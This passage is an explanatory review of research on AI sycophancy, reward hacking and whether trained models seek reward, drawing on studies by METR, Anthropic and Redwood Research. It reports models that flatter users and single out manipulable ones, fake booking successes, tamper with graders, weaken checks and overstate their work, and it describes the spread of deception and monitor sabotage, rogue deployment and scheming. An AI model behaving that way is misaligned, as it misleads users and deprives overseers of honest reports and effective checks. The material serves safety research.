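Raters also overvalue length. A long answer looks thorough, and a hurried rater may not check whether the extra paragraphs add anything. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier example of reward hacking from Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long answers of lower quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favoured features such as verbosity more than people did, so raters' preferences explain only part of the bias. Padding usually wastes the reader's time without misleading them, and it is easier to measure than flattery because developers can count words.

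### When the user does the rating

Users know things that hired raters don't, including what they meant by the question. They also have a stake in the answer. The best evidence of how that affects their ratings comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

The team tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose readers had voted that the poster was at fault, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by construction. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply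 said visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's most quoted figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, needs careful reading. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the chart shows how far each model's rate was from the human rate of 39%. The 48% average for that set therefore seems to be a gap in percentage points, which would put the models near 87%. The rates also count only replies that clearly took a side, typically under a third of the answers to those requests. On 6,560 statements that described harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side.

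In one experiment on the effects of such endorsement, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict of their own with a model in an eight-turn live chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed what they had done at about the rate of leading commercial systems, and half to a model that did not. After one conversation, participants who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had talked to the endorsing model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

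The participants nevertheless trusted the endorsing model more, rated its replies as better and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Across the paper's experiments, replies that endorsed the user scored between 9% and 15% higher for quality. People often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the model that made people less willing to apologise.

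The paper compared endorsement with disapproval but had no neutral condition, so its results cannot show how either compares with no advice. Readers had condemned the Reddit posters, but in the live chats the participant's own account was the only evidence of who was at fault, and some participants may have been right. Nearly all the measures record intentions and opinions rather than later behaviour. In two related experiments with written scenarios, neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human changed sycophancy's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

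Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, but Williams and colleagues had tested that step two years earlier with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the model in a therapy-style chat was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. In a booking service whose booking tool always failed, the simulated customers could not see the error messages and tended to give a thumbs-down to any mention of a failure, so the model learned to report bookings it had not made.

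Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to manipulate and had the rest prefer sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate answers. This behaviour earns the highest average reward. Suppose bad advice earns +1 from a manipulable user and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.96, giving everyone bad advice averages −0.96, and giving each group what it rewards averages 1.00. The gain from targeting the 2% is small, but training on the other 98% of conversations doesn't discourage it, as long as users' messages contain some clue to which group they belong to.

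Using hired raters limits the risk that the model will exploit an individual rater's weaknesses. The model usually has no information about who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. When users do the rating, the model can also exploit weaknesses they reveal in the conversation.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking service the model stopped claiming false successes and began talking customers out of their trips. Standard tests, including those from Sharma and colleagues, often showed no change. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original.

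Williams and colleagues used simulated users, not real people, and acknowledge that the simulated feedback exaggerates some behaviour. Their experiments show that training can find and exploit a small group of users if that group gives such feedback. It is unknown how many real users give it, though OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

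Crude forms of sycophancy have become rare. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) gave recent models tests modelled on those of Sharma and colleagues and found rates at or near zero, including 0% throughout for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The samples were small, and *Narration-of-Thought* treats the result as a sign that the tests have become too easy. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can overcorrect. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies than earlier versions.

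Independent tests of subtler forms of sycophancy are less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend by release date since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini at 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where higher means more sycophantic, so the third generation was about as sycophantic as the first.

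Chatbots still have difficulty with moral grey areas. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian broadcaster's version of a German report from November 2026, covers a study in which researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions. In each, somebody describes their own selfish, reckless or manipulative behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, but some gave way on milder questions, such as whether white lies to a partner are acceptable. The models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer, far shorter than many real conversations.

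Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without background information. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This effect arises during use, not training, and could grow as assistants remember more about their users.

When a confident user is wrong, current assistants may keep to the facts but yield in other ways. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* describes a journalist who argued with ChatGPT about climate change, claiming expertise and inventing a study to support false statements. ChatGPT stayed with the scientific consensus, but when the journalist threatened to leave, it apologised for defending its earlier answers. This was one person's informal test. The same article mentions a report from UNESCO and University College London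 which found that many models can state the facts about climate change but quickly abandon them under pressure.

### When pleasing people is helping them

In most of what assistants do, pleasing the rater doesn't conflict with helping them. Someone who asks for a funny birthday poem and laughs at it has been helped. Adults are also entitled to decide what they want from a conversation, and a researcher who overrules their ratings replaces their judgement with somebody else's. On this view, a high rating is usually good evidence of help, and people who worry about sycophancy exaggerate the exceptions.

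Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta provide the best evidence for this view. They had an AI grader examine three public collections of human comparisons and measured the share of pairs where the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share where it agreed less.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
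| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims where agreeing was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the simple explanation that ratings teach models to flatter because people like flattery. The Chatbot Arena results in the last column complicate this conclusion. Those voters were real users, and their preference for agreement was strongest on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. The collections also differ in other ways, including their mix of questions, so who was choosing may not fully explain the difference.

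Optimisation can also turn a weak preference among raters into a large effect on the model. In HH-RLHF the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, so raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. If nothing else separated two answers, training to the optimum at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer over its rival by about 1.4, and at β = 0.1 by about 35. Real answers differ in many ways, though, and Sharma and colleagues' mixed results show that optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy.

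It is also harder to show that sycophancy harms people than that they prefer it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that even chatbots made unusually sycophantic for its experiments did not polarise people's choices. Cheng and colleagues did find effects, but these count as harm only if the participants should have been more willing to apologise, which some would dispute.

The objection fails most clearly where people's own aims determine which answer is better. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted to find the right answer and earned more when they did, and RLHF made them worse at it. The simulated customers wanted a ticket. Concluding that the higher-rated answer served them worse doesn't require overruling their values. The evidence is much less informative about the grieving woman or the novelist, because what would help them depends on what they want from the conversation and on facts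 the assistant may not have. Asking people again later would help here, but Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings straight after the chat, when the flattering advice had already made them more certain that they were right.

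## Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task

After RLHF, the models Wen and colleagues trained wrote faulty programs that often passed every test the student evaluators tried. Training had raised the reward as intended, but the programs did not do the task. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It can happen with any kind of grader.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, trace the problem to objectives with a clever, easy solution that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. In their example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Capping the reward doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because a robot that sees no mess already earns the maximum.

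### Overoptimisation, honest error and tampering

Overoptimisation describes a training run, while a hack is a particular way of earning a score. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach because the office gets cleaner when it uses more. For a while the reward and the cleaning improve together. If training continues until the robot damages clean desks by soaking them, the designer has overoptimised. If the robot learns to pour bleach down the drain, it has found a hack. Hacks can cause overoptimisation, but a model can also hack a few tasks while most of its work is still improving.

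An honest error is a failed attempt at the task itself. Suppose a model writes a calendar program that doesn't handle leap years, and the tests happen not to include one. The program gets full marks despite the mistake, but it is still an attempt at a calendar. A program that contained only the dates in the tests would be a hack. An outsider cannot always tell which has happened. In one task from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the instructions allowed only a few operations from a software library. Models often used forbidden ones, and the scorer often failed to detect this and gave them very high scores. METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, left the task out of its count of reward hacks because the models might have forgotten the instruction.

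Reward tampering means changing the scoring mechanism itself. When METR gave a programming-contest problem to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, o3 submitted a trivial program and replaced the function that graded solutions with one that always reported success. Copying from an answer key is also a hack, but it leaves the grading unchanged. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of hacking, but consider the boundary between the two imprecise because a designer could in principle write a reward that forbids tampering.

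### Why a simplified reward is almost never safe to optimise

Every practical reward leaves out part of what its designer wants. Skalse and colleagues asked whether such a proxy can be safe, meaning that raising its score never makes the real result worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is safe in this sense.

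"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the second result. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans the same set of rooms. This reward sometimes gives equal scores to sets that the owner values differently, but it never gives the worse set a higher score.

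That guarantee fails once the robot can vary what it does from day to day. Compare two robots by their average daily scores:

| What the robot does | Reward for attic and bedroom | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic and bedroom every day | 2 | 2 |
| Cleans the whole house on five days out of six, and nothing on the other | 1.67 | 2.5 |

The reward favours the robot that never cleans the kitchen, and the owner is better off with the one that takes a day off.

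Skalse and colleagues show that one can construct a mixture like this for any simplified reward. To the owner, a clean attic and bedroom every day is worth the same as a clean house on two-thirds of days. Under the reward, it is worth the same as a clean house every day. So if the robot stops cleaning only the attic and bedroom, and instead cleans the whole house on more than two-thirds of days but not all of them, the owner gains and the reward falls. The two measures can avoid such a gap only if they place every behaviour at the same point on the scale between worst and best, in which case they rank all behaviours identically and the proxy simplifies nothing. The only exception is a reward that gives every behaviour the same score, which cannot teach a model anything.

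The theorem holds for any continuous range of behaviours, so a designer can't avoid it by considering only behaviours that score close to the maximum. A language model has such a range, because it gives each possible answer a probability and training can shift those probabilities by any amount. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model doesn't avoid the theorem either, since the models within a given distance still form a continuous range. For any finite list of behaviours, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a safe proxy exists that still tells some of them apart.

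The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows that a reversal exists, not that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless reversals, where something excellent gets a low score. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and it counts a proxy as hackable only if the model that scores best on it earns less true reward than the model that training started from. By that standard, the reward for the attic and bedroom is not hackable for a robot that used to clean each room half the time, because the owner used to get 1.5 on average and now gets at least 2.

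Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from human judgements are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a model on such rewards in a controlled setting, then checking the model itself before release rather than relying on its score.

### From flattery to hard-coded answers

Flattery exploits human raters in the same way that hard-coded answers exploit automatic tests. A rater judges how an answer reads, so a model can score well with a pleasing answer that is wrong. A unit test, a short automatic check on one piece of a program, covers only what that piece outputs. For example, a test might check that a sorting function returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. A function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input will pass.

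Test scores have a maximum, unlike reward model scores, but a fake function that passes the tests gets the same score as a real one. Training reinforces whichever version the model writes. On easy tasks, that will usually be a real solution. If a task is too hard for the model, the only attempts that pass, and so get reinforced, may be fakes.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put ratings, AI judges and automatic tests into a single framework. All three compress what people want into a simpler score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument with the same conclusion may earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the model exploits. Some hacks exploit surface features such as length or politeness, some use invented reasoning that leads to the required answer, some exploit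 the weaknesses of a particular judge, and some rewrite the tests. They expect models to move from exploiting surface features towards rewriting tests as they become more capable, but this is a hypothesis in a survey, and the evidence on how capability affects hacking is mixed.

Hacks of learned rewards can be fairly harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The trained models mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit.

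Rogero also notes that similar failures occur without reinforcement learning. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied models trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

METR gives models programming and AI research tasks that a computer scores automatically. In one of them, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared its output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the running software for the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also switched off the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

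On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass, and seeing it may also have led the model to try. The tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different software. The true rates are probably higher, because one of METR's detection methods found some hacks that the other had missed.

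Older systems hacked their rewards without understanding what the designers wanted. The software that learned to steer a boat in the video game CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could not recognise that circling for bonus points was cheating. That explanation does not fit o3, which answered no ten times out of ten when METR showed it the plan for the graphics-chip program and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently answered yes.

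METR then tested whether clearer instructions would reduce hacking. It ran o3 on each version of the prompt for one RE-Bench task 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
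| The program will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any wording helped. METR admits that the Alzheimer's prompt was somewhat contrived and that the model may have noticed this. METR paid human testers more for higher scores, which gave them a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one who exploited a task the way the models did.

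METR's tests are not part of training, so a model receives no reward during them. METR therefore treats the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced. The cheating does not show whether o3 was trying to obtain reward or had only learned a habit of exploiting scoring code.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it robust against serious attempts to stop it. According to Rogero, METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version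 of a test called MirrorCode, often by elaborate routes. That figure does not measure how often Opus 4.6 hacks in ordinary use.

The report is a weak basis for comparing companies. Each company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, and could ask METR to remove non-public details. METR also says it avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

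In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, cheated more than any other public model it had run on the same suite of software tasks. On one task, Rogero reports, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR normally uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The cheating made it hard to measure how capable the model was, and METR considered none of these figures reliable.

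The following month, OpenAI models being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on the test.

### Whether more capable models hack more

The studies Rogero reviews agree that hacks have become more elaborate as models have improved, but differ on whether hacking has become more frequent. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with deliberately contradictory tests, gave a similar result, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models hacked less.

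Greater capability may reduce reward hacking in one way and increase it in another. A stronger model can solve more tasks properly, so fewer of its successes depend on a hack, but it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss. The net effect would then depend on how hard the tasks are and how well the designers have protected the scoring. A benchmark by Thaman (2026) provides some support for this, because models that did not hack on its standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. If that holds generally, a model's low hacking rate may only mean that the tasks were easy for it.

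Researchers also disagree about what to count as reward hacking. Cursor had another AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Looking up an existing fix would be good practice for a programmer, but the result then doesn't show whether Claude can find the fix itself.

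Two newer comparisons show how much the choice of test matters. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the ranking. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 also had the lowest cheating rate on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, at 11%, against 75% for Gemini. But the next-lowest rate was 39%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI model on that list must have cheated in at least 39% of cases. CheatBench may not have included the same OpenAI models. Even so, both comparisons show large differences between developers, which suggests that training choices matter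 as well as capability.

Reward hacking also happens outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real programming sessions between people and AI agents. It found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their own work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

### From hacked tests to other misbehaviour

A faked test result usually does limited damage. The larger worry is that learning to fake results also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero's summary, once a model had learned to hack its training tasks, it became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. "Emergent" means that the behaviour appears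 without direct training for it.

Wang and colleagues propose that this spread occurs because shortcuts teach a general strategy. The model learns that satisfying the grader is different from doing the task and often easier, and it can apply this to any form of supervision. Another suggested explanation is that when a model earns a reward for an exploit it knows is forbidden, the update reinforces the exploit and may also reinforce ignoring what people want.

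MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to remove the bad behaviour with RLHF. It disappeared from casual chats but remained in more complex tasks. RLHF mostly uses chat prompts, so the correction may have covered only similar situations. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would conclude that the training had worked.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting was more successful. During training, developers add an instruction saying that reward hacking is acceptable in the task. The model may still write the fake sorting function and earn full marks for it, but it is now following instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience. This is meant to stop the hacking from spreading into other behaviour. The instruction does not make the tests harder to cheat, but developers still find out which ones are easy to exploit.

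This is consistent with METR's experiment with o3 because the two interventions happen at different stages. Inoculation prompting gives a model permission to cheat during training, which affects what it learns from a successful exploit. METR told o3 not to cheat after it had been trained, and found little change in what it did.

Rogero reports that nobody understands very well why the method works, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later showed that after common remedies, a model can still behave badly when the prompt contains particular triggers, even though it may behave well in most tests.

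How developers give permission also seems to matter. Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, instead of placing an instruction in each training prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, report that the documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack.

### Rewarding what the rules forbid

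Developers also try to prevent misbehaviour through character training, in which they directly train a model to follow a behaviour document, a statement of how it should act. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether this protects a model when later training rewards it for breaking the document's rules.

They started from gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can modify. They wrote short behaviour documents with rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations, and two easily measured rules, to prefer certain cheeses and to be pro-American. The model learned the rules from synthetic documents and example answers, then from reinforcement learning in which an AI judge scored its answers against the rules. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheese, which it had rarely done before.

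In the first test, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests if they were written as maths problems. Without character training, the model went from answering 8% of such requests harmfully to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up by 120 steps. A model whose document had no rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

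Character training did not keep the models from breaking their rules. The character-trained models differed more in their reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply to the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

The second test used programming tasks with scoring that a model could exploit. Khursheed and colleagues measured the effect on ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the contradictory tests only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the hacking rate of the model without character training rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, even when about a quarter of each training step consisted of questions on which they were rewarded for following the rules, including the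 rule against gaming evaluations. Those questions were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, and their effect there did not carry over to multi-step programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that RLHF corrected a model's behaviour in chat but not on complex tasks.

Character training still had some effect outside the tasks that rewarded cheating. On simple written tasks with exploitable grading, such as a thank-you note that earned points for counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the other model, even after they had learned to cheat at programming. Khursheed and colleagues also compared versions of the document that gave no reasons for its rules, simply said the rules were binding, or derived them from American interests, and the resulting models behaved much alike.

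Khursheed and colleagues also found almost none of the extreme misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen spread from reward hacking, with or without character training. Some milder measures got slightly worse. Hacking therefore does not always lead to sabotage and deception, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differed. Khursheed and colleagues used only one small model and did one training run for each version of the document. They also made every programming task exploitable, which is harsher than ordinary training, where developers try to remove exploits.

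However, they found that on the ImpossibleBench tasks that use real software projects, other AI models reading the transcripts caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. Penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep hacking. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code so that they no longer earn a reward.

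## Does the trained model itself want the reward?

METR's tests did not establish whether o3 cheated to get a high score or out of a habit of exploiting scoring code. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the scoring changes or stops.

Training does select for high reward, but a high average reward cannot show whether the model aims at it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a video-game experiment in which the designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. During training, an agent that only ran right, one that wanted the coin and one that wanted the reward would all have earned the same score. Moving the coin shows whether an agent wants the coin. To find out whether it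 wants the reward, researchers have to change what earns reward, make sure the agent knows about the change, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

### How reward changes a network

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner made the best-known argument that reward does not normally become a trained system's goal. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that RLHF typically uses.

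Turner's argument starts from what reward does in these methods. It is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network, strengthening the computations that led to a well-rewarded action. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people picture something the system enjoys and would like more of.

An update can only act on computations that took place. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The network has been processing the rubbish in front of it, so the update after each press strengthens steps such as recognising rubbish and moving the gripper towards it. If the network computed nothing about the button, the update strengthens no computations about the button.

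This training gives the robot habits of putting away rubbish. If it later discovers that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. Turner compares this to people who know that a drug would feel extremely rewarding and avoid it because of what they would become.

Training keeps whatever earns the most reward, but Turner argues that this need not eventually produce a model that seeks reward. He compares it to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. If reward always arrives together with something else, such as reaching the right-hand end of a game level, then training selects for that other thing just as strongly.

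Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action. Turner points out that a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A language model also learns only from the answers it happens to write.

The argument allows for exceptions. Someone who eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be strengthens that way of thinking, and may come to act for the sake of reward. Turner also expects intelligent systems to develop some weaker, secondary interest in reward. His conclusion therefore depends on how often a network is already thinking about reward when it is updated.

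### What Turner has withdrawn and what would refute him

Turner restated his position in December 2025 but gave up one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the system had no concept of reward. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own begins. Turner now accepts that thoughts about reward could be present from the start and that training could strengthen them.

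He gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains many stories about clever AIs that chase reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may behave like them. It has also been easier than he expected to steer language models towards whatever priorities developers choose, which would include reward.

He still claims that reward is not a system's goal by definition, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal itself. Only the last claim is a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

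Turner also thinks that the term "reward hacking" has confused the debate, because people use it both for finding an unintended way to score well and for pursuing a high score for its own sake. He sees almost all of the hacking observed so far as the first kind, such as a model hard-coding the answers to a set of tests. As evidence that models do not pursue the score itself, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic's researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken.

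That experiment tests only tampering. A model could care a great deal about its score and still leave the scoring code alone, for instance because doing the task well was an easier way to get a high score. Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on models that pursue reward without tampering, and that different motives can produce identical behaviour.

He has made two predictions whose failure could prove him wrong. The first is that no published result will show a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning that both chooses reward over the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. When the system has a clear choice between getting extra reward and finishing the task, it must take the reward more than 70% of the time across varied situations. Influencing the signal could mean altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the score. Results don't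 count if the researchers told the model to maximise reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.

The second prediction is about where such behaviour would come from. To refute it, a result would have to meet the conditions of the first prediction and also rule out that the model was imitating stories about AI. It could do this by showing the behaviour in a model whose training text never mentioned AI, by showing that the behaviour remained after the "AI behaving badly" stereotype was removed from a model, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

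### Why a model might learn to aim at its grader

Turner concedes that language models have learned about graders before reinforcement learning begins. His opponents start from this point and add that guessing what a grader will score highly increases reward on nearly every task.

If a small network chooses between two buttons and only the left one ever gives a reward, the network learns to press left. It will keep pressing left after the designers move the reward to the right button, so it was not pursuing the reward. If the rewarded button instead changes throughout training and the network receives clues about which one it is, always pressing left earns the reward about half the time, while using the clues earns it nearly every time. Training therefore favours a network that uses the clues to find the rewarded button.

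Training a language model is more like the changing buttons. One task rewards code that passes tests, another a polite answer, and a third covering every item on a rubric. Working out what the grader is looking for helps with all of these tasks, while a fixed habit helps with only some. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern went further and disputed Turner's essay, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

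Some researchers take a position in between. They think that models like o3 try to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what a grader would accept than to what the user meant. Such a model would tamper with a test to make it pass, but would not necessarily overwrite its own reward if it could.

### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people who find reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously. It defines a fitness-seeker as a model that pursues its own success in the selection process, or something close to that success, such as reward.

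Its argument is based on simplicity. A single goal that applies to every task may gain strength from all of them, while a habit gains strength only from the tasks it suits. A model could also seek reward as a means to some long-term purpose, which AI safety researchers call scheming. But a schemer has to keep in mind why it is cooperating and when to stop. That reasoning is never useful in training, so it may fade and leave a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

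The classic reward-seeker wants the highest reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. Another kind cares only about the reward that training credits to its current action. Training algorithms calculate this credit, called the return, from the rewards that follow the action:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get one reward at the end, so every action in the episode has the same return. The two kinds of model then behave identically in training, and a developer couldn't tell from the scores which one it had produced. A model that cares only about its current action might be safer, because a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize power. But Redwood Research finds this only slightly reassuring, because the model might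 still find ways to cooperate across its actions.

A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the model that developers deploy, and will give up reward for that. This affects how easily developers could detect it. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers put a model in an isolated container, give it control of its own training there, and truthfully tell it so. A pure reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals what it is. An influence-seeker should behave well, because misbehaving could prevent its deployment. Even a reward-seeker may behave well if it doesn't believe the developers.

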